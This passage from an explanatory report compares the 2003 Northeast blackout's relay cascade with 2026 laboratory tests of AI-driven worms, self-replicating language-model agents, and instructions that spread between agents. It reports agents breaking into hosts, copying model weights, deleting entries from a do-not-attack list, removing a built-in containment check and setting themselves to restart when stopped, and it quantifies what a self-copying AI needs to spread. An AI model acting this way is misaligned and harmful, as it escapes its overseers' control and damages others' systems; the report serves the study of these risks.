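On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) links at least 11 deaths to the blackout.

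The failure spread mostly through relays, which monitor power lines and generators and disconnect them when readings indicate danger. Each relay followed its own rule independently, but every disconnection changed the readings elsewhere on the grid and triggered more relays. Operators could not keep up, which makes the blackout a case of runaway automation. Like the selling program in the flash crash, the relays that spread the failure worked as designed.

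### How losing one line overloads the next

In 2003, power plants had to produce electricity at the moment customers used it, because storing large amounts was too expensive. Operators also had little control over the route electricity took. Power divides among all available paths, and more of it flows through those with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves to the remaining lines almost at once.

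Suppose four identical lines bring 1,200 megawatts to a city, 300 on each, and each line disconnects if its load exceeds 450. After one line fails, the other three carry 400 each and stay connected. After a second failure, the last two would have to carry 600 each, so they disconnect too and the city loses power. With 20 such lines carrying 300 megawatts each, losing two would raise the load on each remaining line to only 333.

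Real relays on transmission lines usually measure voltage and current rather than power, and calculate

apparent impedance = voltage / current

During a short circuit the current jumps and the voltage drops, so the ratio of voltage to current falls sharply. The relay disconnects the line if the ratio stays below a set value for long enough. Many relays also have a backup setting, called zone 3, that detects short circuits well beyond the relay's own line. It waits a second or two so that equipment closer to the fault can act first. Because it has to detect distant faults, it reacts to a smaller fall in the ratio, and a heavy load can also trigger it.

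At 4:05:57 p.m., the zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, the last high-voltage route into northern Ohio from the southeast, although there was no short circuit. The line was carrying about 120 percent of its rated current, and the voltage at one end was 90.8 percent of normal, so the ratio of voltage to current was about a quarter lower than at rated current and normal voltage.

The same kind of chain had caused the Northeast blackout of 1965. A backup relay opened one of five lines from a power plant in Ontario because the line's load exceeded the relay's setting, and the other four disconnected within 2.5 seconds. The blackout affected 30 million people.

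### An hour of slow failures and seven fast minutes

| Time on August 14 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software stops working at FirstEnergy, the utility that serves Cleveland and Akron |
| 3:05 to 3:41 p.m. | Three of its high-voltage lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 3:39 to 4:08 p.m. | Sixteen smaller lines in northern Ohio fail |
| 4:05:57 p.m. | Sammis-Star disconnects and the wider cascade begins |
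| 4:10:38 p.m. | Cleveland loses its last high-voltage link to Pennsylvania, and a huge power surge begins |
| 4:10:45 p.m. | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 4:13 p.m. | The cascade is over |

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled while processing an alarm. When the server running the program failed at 2:41 p.m., a backup computer took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

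The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The rest of the system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighboring grid operators, some of whom phoned to ask about failed lines. FirstEnergy's operators did not believe these reports until about 3:42 p.m., by which time all three high-voltage lines were out. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had received warnings but did not read them.

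The three lines were loaded below their emergency ratings, at 44, 88 and 93 percent, when they hit trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the smaller lines, which heated up, stretched and sagged until they touched something below. This took time, with one line carrying 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

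In the five minutes after the Sammis-Star line disconnected, relays disconnected 13 more important lines because of zone 3 settings or others that worked the same way. The Task Force estimates that without these settings, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service long enough to give people between 15 minutes and an hour to respond. It concludes that the relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

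Operators in New York had almost no warning. According to the *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005) by NYISO, the state's grid operator, the first sign was a shift of about 100 megawatts at 4:06 p.m., then one of 700 megawatts three minutes later. At 4:10:39 p.m. a surge of roughly 4,000 megawatts arrived, and within six seconds New York had lost its links to Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

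### The cut that could have prevented it

The last good chance to intervene came before the Sammis-Star line disconnected. Simulations by the Task Force indicate that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have brought the line's current down to 101 percent of its rating and raised the voltage to 95.9 percent. That cut, about 2.4 percent of the demand eventually lost, would have averted the blackout. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and the area had no equipment to do so automatically when voltage fell.

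Two days in 1996 suggest that such a cut can work in practice. On July 2, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and started a blackout that affected 2 million people in the West. Similar conditions arose the next day, but an operator disconnected some customers by hand as the voltage around Boise began to collapse, and the disturbance spread no further.

### Why the cascade stopped where it did

The swings in voltage and current shrank as they traveled, until they were too small to set off relays. The Task Force compares them to ripples from a stone thrown into a pond.

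Stronger parts of the grid also absorbed the swings. The mid-Atlantic grid had a network of 500-kilovolt lines, and the utility American Electric Power, south and west of the failures, had 765-kilovolt lines. These could carry large shifts in power, and a dense network spreads a shift over many lines, as in the example with 20 lines. The cascade instead moved through western Ohio and Michigan, which had fewer lines, so each had to take a larger share.

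Finally, the cascade cut the connections it needed in order to spread. When Cleveland lost its link to Pennsylvania, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to travel around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700 in roughly a second. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, were among the first to disconnect in this surge, because relays on long lines respond to a wider range of readings. The last major link, from New Jersey to New York, disconnected six seconds later.

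After that, almost no power could flow between the Northeast and the grid to its south and west, so the cascade could not spread back that way. The larger part of the eastern grid kept running, with about 3,700 megawatts more generation than it needed. The affected area accounted for only about a tenth of the eastern grid's total demand. Quebec had only small disruptions because it exchanges power with its neighbors mainly through direct-current links, which do not pass on swings the way alternating-current lines do.

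The relays that caused this separation were installed to protect individual lines and generators, not to contain a blackout, and operators played no part in the split. The boundary was therefore mostly a self-limiting factor, although it depended on equipment that people had installed. The cascade resembled a worm that crashes the hosts it needs to spread.

### Islands that survived and islands that collapsed

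Within seconds the separated Northeast broke into smaller areas called islands. An island can keep running only if its generators match its demand. The grid's alternating current normally completes 60 cycles a second. This frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and generators disconnect if it falls too far.

| Island | Generation and demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces | Close to balance, after exporting about 600 megawatts to New York | Most of it kept its power |
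| Western New York and a small part of Ontario | Large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence | Kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts |
| Eastern New York, including New York City | Nearly 7,000 megawatts too little generation | Dark by about 4:20 p.m. |
| Most of Ontario | Too little generation, while still sending 2,500 megawatts toward Michigan | Widespread collapse just before 4:12 p.m. |

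Northwestern Ontario also kept its power. *Blackout 2003*, by the province's grid operator, IESO, attributes this to protective equipment that split the grid at Wawa, near Lake Superior.

People had installed automatic equipment to limit such failures by disconnecting groups of customers when the frequency drops. In eastern New York it cut off 7,115 megawatts of demand, but the frequency kept falling and more generators shut down. Even after the cascade ended, New England's operators had to keep voltages from collapsing, and by 4:40 p.m. they had started extra generators and cut about 500 megawatts of demand.

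The explanation of the last few minutes is less certain than the rest. When the Task Force published its report, its simulation had reached only 4:10:40 p.m., five seconds before the Northeast separated. Measurements show which areas separated and which survived, but the investigators could offer only their best hypotheses about why some of the later failures happened. They received no useful information about why 40 percent of the generators that shut down during or after the cascade did so.

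### The cost and benefit of protective shutdown

Automatic disconnection made the blackout larger. Only 29 generators shut down before the big surge. Another 50 followed in the next seven seconds, and 431 shut down after the Northeast had separated. Each shutdown left less power in the generator's island, and many generators disconnected before the automatic cuts in demand could restore the balance.

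Some of these shutdowns were unnecessary. Some generators disconnected when the voltage fell to 90 percent of normal or even earlier, although low voltage alone may not endanger a generator. The Task Force suggests a threshold no higher than 80 percent where such protection is needed at all. Better settings might have saved some islands, though eastern New York would probably have collapsed anyway because the swings there were so large.

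But protection also kept the equipment able to restart. Excessive current can melt power lines, and large changes in frequency can break the blades of a generator's turbine. Generators that disconnect before they are damaged can help rebuild the grid. NYISO reports that operators in western New York manually shut down some plants prone to overheating as they became thermally unstable, which allowed the plants to restart quickly.

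New York restored service in under 30 hours. Ontario's grid was also back within 30 hours, according to IESO, but the province stayed in a state of emergency until August 22 while its power plants returned to full production. Parts of the United States waited four days for power. Recovery took much longer than the seven-minute cascade, but less time than replacing many damaged generators and transformers, which could take months because large ones are usually built to order.

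In the formula for total harm, protective shutdown increased the number of customers affected but greatly reduced the duration. If the blackout cost $6 billion, the estimate in *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, and lasted two days on average, three months without power would cost $270 billion at the same daily rate. The daily cost would probably rise as backup generators ran out of fuel and supplies of water and food failed.

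### Physical limits and their gaps

Some of the limits on the cascade would hold whatever software controlled the grid. Power cannot flow between disconnected lines, and an island cannot supply more than its generators produce. Faulty software can start a cascade or keep operators from noticing it, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did, but it cannot change the physics of how power flows. Full network links limited Slammer in a similar way, no matter what it was programmed to send.

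Despite these limits, the blackout affected 50 million people. The limits apply to a disturbance that spreads through the grid from one place. Software with access to control systems in several regions could start a separate disturbance in each, and its commands would not weaken with distance as voltage swings do.

The recovery was quick because the protection worked. If software disabled that protection or deliberately damaged equipment, the same physical laws would make the harm worse, because nothing would disconnect a line before it melted or a turbine before it broke. A cascade might still stop at the same boundary, but the area inside it could lack normal power for months.

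## AI-driven worms in test networks, 2026

Slammer could infect only computers running one family of database programs, and the Morris worm only two kinds of machine. A single AI-driven worm can use many different weaknesses because the AI model that runs it examines each machine and works out an attack for it, so its targets are not fixed in advance.

In 2026 several research groups built AI-driven worms and released them in closed test networks. The worms spread without human help, although much more slowly than Slammer. These tests are the most direct evidence of how the older limits apply to AI agents, but the researchers made spreading easier than it would be in a well-defended network.

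### Thirty-three hosts in seven days

A team led by University of Toronto researchers carried out the most detailed test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers. These resembled a company's servers, office machines and connected devices such as cameras and printers. Each run started from one copy of the worm, and nobody guided it after that.

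The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so no AI company could have stopped the worm by cutting off access.

| Stage | Average number of hosts | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95 percent |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70 percent |
| New copy started running | 20.4 | 62 percent |

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, or 70 percent. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but they divided by 31.3, the average number of hosts whose weakness the worm had identified. A setup error made one host impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, so the highest possible average was 32.3 hosts.

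About a third of the worm's break-in attempts succeeded, or 337 of 996 when the results for individual hosts are added up. The paper gives a figure of 44 percent, but this seems to cover only the attempts that had identified the right weakness, which were 82 percent of the total. The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often with a different copy.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, an average of a little over three hosts a day. In the last two days it gained about two a day. Going from one copy to half the network takes about four doublings, so each took 30 hours on average, compared with 1.2 hours for WannaCry and a published figure of about 8.5 seconds for Slammer. The worm was slow because it sent hundreds of requests to the model for each target.

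Growth was roughly linear from the start, whereas the logistic equation predicts exponential growth while most hosts are still uninfected. The test setup may explain this. All the copies in a run shared a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so extra copies could not speed up the worm much, and only one copy at a time could attack any given host.

Saturation set in gradually because some hosts were much harder to compromise than others. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest host. The six hardest hosts received almost a third of all attempts but accounted for only 19 of the 337 successes. A worm can therefore slow down long before it runs out of vulnerable hosts.

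The network was also unusually easy to spread through. Every host had at least one weakness that the researchers had planted, none had security software that could detect or block the worm, and every host could reach every other. Guan and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the worm could find rare vulnerable machines or survive against active defenders. However, they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they used a fairly small model from 2025.

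### Tests in which the model copied itself

In the Toronto runs, new copies sent their requests to a shared pool of processors, so they did not need their own model. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the harder task of copying the model too (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

Each run had three stages:

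1. The agent broke into a web server with one planted weakness.
2. It copied model weights and the software for running an agent to that server.
3. It started the model there. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The agents used Claude models from Anthropic, GPT models from OpenAI, or open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba. Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

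| Model | Gained full control | Produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 | 16 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 81 percent |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 45 of 47 | 0 of 47 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 77 of 85 | 0 of 85 | 0 percent |
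| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 34 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 33 percent |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 percent |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 13 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 | 19 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 33 percent |

Breaking in was easier than copying for the Claude and GPT models. Claude Opus 4 gained full control every time but produced only two working copies. The success rate rose to 81 percent within nine months, entirely because copying improved.

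In the Toronto tests, breaking into a host was harder than starting a new copy of the worm there. Once the worm had full control of a host, it started a new copy in 88 percent of cases, partly because the researchers had given it tools that automated much of the process. In a separate Toronto test, copies that had to set up their own model succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy in a chain to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The agents gained full control of 64 percent of the first servers, 94 percent of the second and 96 percent of the third, so the later servers were no harder to break into. Most of the failures happened during copying. Air and colleagues report that the usual causes were file transfers that took too long and tasks that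 exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. Better software could fix both problems.

In one test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself without any intervention along a chain from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, before the researchers ended the test. If each step had a 33 percent chance of success, about one chain in 27 would complete all three. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but the repeated trials are a better guide to how often one would succeed.

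These servers were even easier targets than the Toronto hosts. The instructions named the server and told the agent to break in and copy itself, and each server stored its own login details where a successful attacker could read them. The test therefore measured whether the models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would try on their own. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

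Some models refused to take part, a limit that earlier worms did not have. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the time at the first step of the chain, never at the second and 78 percent at the third. Air and colleagues suspect that the name of one target caused many of the refusals at the third step. A limit that depends on such details is easy to get around, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

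### How many targets each copy needs

If each copy tries every suitable target once, the worm's reproduction number (R) is the number of suitable targets per copy times the success rate. At a success rate of 33 percent, three targets give an R of about one, so the worm keeps growing only if each copy has more than three. The table lists the number of targets at which R equals one for the open-weight models.

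| Model and step | Success rate | Targets needed for an R of one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first copy | 33 percent | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, first copy | 13 percent | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first copy | 19 percent | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second copy | 9 percent | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third copy | 6 percent | 15.7 |

Lasting growth depends on what the copies can do, so the later steps matter most. Claude Opus 4.6's low requirement of 1.2 targets applies only to Opus itself, because the copies it installed ran Qwen3.5-122B and would have had that model's lower success rates.

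With only 48 trials, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be between 22 and 47 percent, which would put the break-even number between 2.1 and 4.6. Counting the model's 11 refusals as failures would raise the break-even number from 3.0 to 3.7.

Even if each copy had five targets and a 33 percent chance of taking each one, for an R of about 1.7, a line starting from one copy would die out about 22 percent of the time. If a copy could try each target three times and the attempts were independent, its chance of taking a given target would rise from 33 to 70 percent.

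The Toronto worm started a new copy in about 30 percent of its attempts, so a copy needed about 3.4 attempts to replace itself. A Slammer copy needed about 57,000 because it guessed addresses at random. But each Slammer copy made thousands of attempts a second, whereas all the copies in a Toronto run together made fewer than ten a day.

This makes them sensitive to how common weak hosts are. If only one Toronto host in ten had been vulnerable and the worm could not tell which, it would have needed about 34 attempts per new copy instead of 3.4. Quick checks that rule out well-protected machines would reduce the number of attempts, but the researchers did not test this.

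### A larger supply of hosts

Earlier worms exploited one flaw or a handful of flaws, which limited how many hosts they could infect. Only one of the 33 Toronto hosts had the Windows flaw that WannaCry used, so WannaCry could have infected only that host, while the AI-driven worm infected about 20.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had deliberately given the hosts a wide variety of weaknesses. Many computers in a real company have the same setup, so a single flaw can expose hundreds of them. But an adaptive worm could use that flaw too, and then attack the machines that don't have it.

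The patch that organizations rushed to install after WannaCry also hindered NotPetya, but patching a single flaw does much less against an adaptive worm. For similar protection, an organization would have to fix outdated software, weak passwords and insecure settings throughout its network.

Newly disclosed flaws give a worm more hosts to infect. Three of the Toronto hosts had flaws that became public in April or May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it gained full control of the hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, with no change to its own code. Slammer appeared six months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, but a worm that can read about new flaws could use them before most organizations have time to install a patch.

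The number of hosts a worm can reach is still finite and depends partly on how the network is built. The 33 Toronto hosts could all reach one another, which Guan and colleagues describe as the worst case. Dividing a network into separate parts would give each copy fewer targets and could bring R below one even if every machine kept its weaknesses.

### Copies that divide up the work

The Morris worm overloaded its hosts because a new copy looked for others only after it was running. Copies of the Toronto worm reserved a target before attacking it, skipped any host that already had the worm, and gave each new copy a list of the remaining targets. Hundreds of copies were therefore unlikely to pile up on one machine and cause the kind of overload that alerted Berkeley's staff to the Morris worm. However, running the model takes a lot of computing power, which an owner might notice.

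Reserving targets matters more for AI agents than for older worms because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time and 18 gave their version of the project exactly the same name. Many copies of a worm might likewise choose the same host if they had no way to divide up targets. The first version of Code Red spread slowly because all its copies worked through the same lists of addresses.

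Some interference between copies remained in the Toronto runs. A few attacks failed even though the copy had done everything right, because the target was no longer working properly. Guan and colleagues think an earlier copy had probably damaged the target in a failed attack.

Coordination between copies also gives defenders traffic to look for. Orman warned in 2003 that messages between copies might expose a quiet worm, and the Toronto worm did produce regular, recognizable network traffic. Its designers had not tried to disguise that traffic, and they expect a more careful attacker would. Defenders might also protect a machine by faking the signs of an infection, as Morris feared they would, though an AI agent may be better than older worms at spotting a fake.

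Worms can spread much faster when their copies share information. In one run, the researchers had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. Its copies found and shared the passwords, and quickly took over much of the network. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one, which they had missed. That copy still had the passwords and started a second wave. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their averages, but it shows how much an imposed limit depends on finding every copy.

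### Defects that the agents repaired

When a mistake in the code held back an earlier worm, a person had to write a better version. The Toronto worm sometimes fixed such mistakes while it was running.

The researchers built in a check meant to keep the worm from starting outside the laboratory. On some types of machine, the check wrongly stopped new copies inside the test network. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the code responsible, removed it and tried again successfully. In another case, a mistake in the network's setup prevented new software from installing, and the agent identified the cause and worked around it.

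The agents also removed limits that were working as intended. The worm carried a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and some copies deleted entries from the list so they could attack those machines. In two runs, a copy set the worm to restart automatically if someone stopped it, although its instructions did not mention this.

None of these changes let the worm out of the test network, because the controls that contained it ran in software outside the simulated computers. A safety check or population control inside the worm's own code is a much weaker limit if the worm can edit that code. An AI-driven worm with a flaw like Morris's one-in-seven rule might detect that its hosts were overloaded and correct the rule, though nobody has tested this.

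### Agents that sabotaged one another

The Toronto copies cooperated because their designers gave them a common goal and a way to coordinate. Anthropic's experiments show what can happen without these.

In one test, Anthropic gave three agents running the same Claude model four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Agents of every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out of the machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code, some of which copied itself, as another agent's.

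Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent forcing out the others or were never settled. Of the runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked out the others. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up their assignments.

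Self-interference could therefore return if two AI-driven worms met on the same hosts, or if copies of one worm ended up with different goals. But it would be an unreliable limit, because an agent that wins by force keeps running. Newer models also seem better at settling such conflicts, which might let rival worms share a network. The fighting itself can do harm, as it did when the agents damaged a system that belonged to someone else.

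Agents can also interfere with each other without hostility. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, some as often as 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This resembles Slammer, whose copies slowed one another down by filling the same connections.

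Newer models are better at coordinating in large groups. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. In the largest groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed almost 900 and 1,000 changes to the shared code, but few of these made it into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Newer models completed most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by keeping to their own files, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so even when they worked on the same files. All the games were still bad, so the better coordination did not produce a better result.

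### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Another type of AI worm is a piece of text that leads an agent to adopt it as a standing instruction and pass it on to other agents. It doesn't break into computers or copy a model. It runs on the models its victims already use, so it needs no computing power of its own.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents connected to messaging apps. According to project data, more than 40,000 OpenClaw agents were active. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network with five models. In 63 percent of trials, the receiving agent saved the text, carried out its instructions and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40 percent for the most resistant model to 84 percent for the least resistant.

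To estimate the reproduction number, R, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent contacts five others in every round of messages. This gives an R of 2.0 to 4.2, and they predict that the least resistant agents would approach saturation within about eight rounds. Nobody has measured how many contacts real agents have, and many of those contacts probably overlap. In a single group chat, for example, every member would soon have the message. The success rates used to calculate R include up to three attempts on each agent. The first attempt succeeded against the most resistant model only 22 percent of the time, which would give an R of 1.1.

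In this model, operators have to clean infected agents very quickly, because a cleaned agent can catch the message again. Even if they cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, between 37 and 58 percent would remain infected. By the same formula, they would need to clean more than two thirds of infected agents each round to stop the least contagious version, and more than four fifths to stop the most contagious.

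Agents on a shared platform load their instructions in the same way, so one message can work on most of them, whereas the Toronto hosts all needed different attacks. Saturation would limit the outbreak to the number of agents on that platform only if the message could not spread to other platforms. Zhang and colleagues adapted their messages to a second agent program and found similar success rates. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, sent a message through a chain of three steps across different platforms without adapting it to each one. They withheld the platforms' names and most of the detailed results while the developers worked on fixes, so the size of this risk is hard to judge.

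These worms have a self-limiting factor that ordinary worms lack. When agents reworded a message, it became vaguer and less commanding with each step, and the average chain in the *AgentWorm* tests lasted 3.0 of a possible 5 steps. But messages that pointed to a fixed web page or an add-on did not weaken this way, and their chains averaged 4.1 and 4.8 steps, respectively. Zha and Wang also produced messages that survived being summarized by other agents.

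An agent can also accidentally stop itself from spreading a worm. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email program instead. An agent that did this could no longer pass on a message by email, much as a crashed computer can no longer spread a worm.

Some evidence indicates that harmful ideas spread less easily between agents than these results suggest. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk easy to reduce for now, but adds that the difficulty of simulating realistic spread may partly explain this finding.

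OpenClaw already has an imposed limit, a sandbox setting that isolates an agent from the rest of the system. This setting stopped the spread completely in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But none of the publicly available OpenClaw configurations they examined had turned on the controls that would have broken the cycle of infection.

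## What a self-copying AI needs: memory, bandwidth and money

The AI-driven worms of 2026 had help getting the hardware to run their models, which was their most expensive requirement. The Toronto researchers gave their worm a pool of processors, and the servers that Palisade's agents broke into were powerful enough to run a model. Outside a laboratory, an AI that copies itself needs machines with enough memory, connections that can carry a very large file, and computing power that somebody pays for. Earlier worms barely had these problems because their programs were tiny.

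### Memory and speed

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's parameters, which are numbers also called weights. The computer needs to hold all of them in memory, because reading them from a disk for every token would be far too slow. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, which is more memory than most home computers have.

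Memory also limits speed, since the computer has to read the parameters again for each token:

tokens per second ≤ memory read per second / size of the parameters used

With this model, a home computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second could write at most about one token a second, even if it had enough memory. A data-center processor that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second could write about 55.

Developers can reduce these demands by rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte, which shrinks the example model to 13.5 gigabytes but lowers its quality somewhat. They can also design models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token, which makes it faster, but a computer still has to store all 26 billion.

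Cheap devices have enough memory for only the smallest models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested a 768-megabyte model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, it produced a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the computer had only 3 gigabytes free.

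Saxton concludes that computing power is no longer the hard part, which may be true of controlling lights. But breaking into a computer is much harder than anything in this test, and even the 4-billion-parameter model did not fit.

### Moving the file

Sending the model's 54 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, so the model is more than 140 million times as large.

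| What the worm sends | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with its headers | 404 bytes | 0.00003 seconds |
| Saxton's model with 1 billion parameters | 768 megabytes | 1 minute |
| 9 billion parameters at half a byte each | 4.5 gigabytes | 6 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters at half a byte each | 13.5 gigabytes | 18 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters at two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 72 minutes |
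| A very large model | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours |

File size alone would still allow fast growth. If every copy sent the 54-gigabyte file to one new machine every 72 minutes, the number of copies would double in that time, the same pace as WannaCry. But home connections often send data much more slowly than they receive it. At 20 megabits per second, each transfer would take six hours.

A new host could avoid a slow upload from the existing copy by downloading the weights from a public website, as Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The website could refuse suspicious requests or remove the file, but removing a popular model would do little to prevent this if other sites also offered it.

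### Whether anyone would notice the traffic

Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider a model's size the biggest practical obstacle to self-copying. They expect moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself now because it needs too many resources. Watkins is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up their existing attacks.

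This objection is strongest for the largest models. A model with 9 billion parameters can fit into 4.5 gigabytes, about as much data as an hour or two of high-definition video. A worm could also send a larger file slowly. At 5 megabits per second, 54 gigabytes would take a day, a small delay if each copy took several days to set up anyway. A company that tracked the total data leaving each machine might still notice.

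Few people monitor their home network. It is normal for a TV box to download several gigabytes in an evening, but not to upload that much. *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on Zhou and Freeman's study, reports that the researchers expect unusual transfers and growing communication between devices to leave visible traces. Internet providers are probably best placed to see these traces, since a single household would see only its own device.

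In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly also objects that the test environments were much easier to attack than real networks, which have monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade replies that a time is approaching when nobody could shut down a rogue AI that copies itself. Both claims could be true, because O'Reilly is describing well-run networks today, and an AI that could not enter those might still survive on neglected machines elsewhere.

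### A model spread across 15 TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested how neglected devices might host an AI. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, $825 in all, and connected them in a local network. Each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, so no single box could hold Gemma4-26B-A4B.

A model processes each token through a series of layers. The researchers put about two layers on each box, so every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, take about 43 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens.

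Boxes in different homes would be slower, though perhaps not by much. If each of 15 transfers between homes added a twentieth of a second, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6. Home routers would be a bigger obstacle, since they usually block connections from outside.

The researchers divided up this model themselves, so the experiment shows that such devices can run a fairly capable AI, but it doesn't show that an AI could install itself on them. Other tests covered installation.

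### Installing a model on an unfamiliar device

A self-copying AI has to find a target, gain the right to run programs on it, get a model working there and spread. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) identifies getting the model working as the step that stops ordinary automated programs. Devices differ in their processors, drivers and software, so instructions that work on one often fail on another.

Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, try to install a different model on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a computer with a powerful graphics card and a small circuit board for robotics. It succeeded on eight. It read the error messages and changed its approach, much as the Toronto worm repaired its own code.

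Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. Small error rates compound, so a model that completes each of four steps 80 percent of the time completes all four only 41 percent of the time. Raising the rate to 95 percent per step nearly doubles the overall success rate, to 81 percent.

GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight Chinese model, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. It tried to install an 8-billion-parameter model on all eight emulated Android devices in a network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

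Three features of the test made this easier than a real outbreak:

- The devices had an open debugging port that did not ask for a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound.
- The researchers had already installed the necessary program on the first device.
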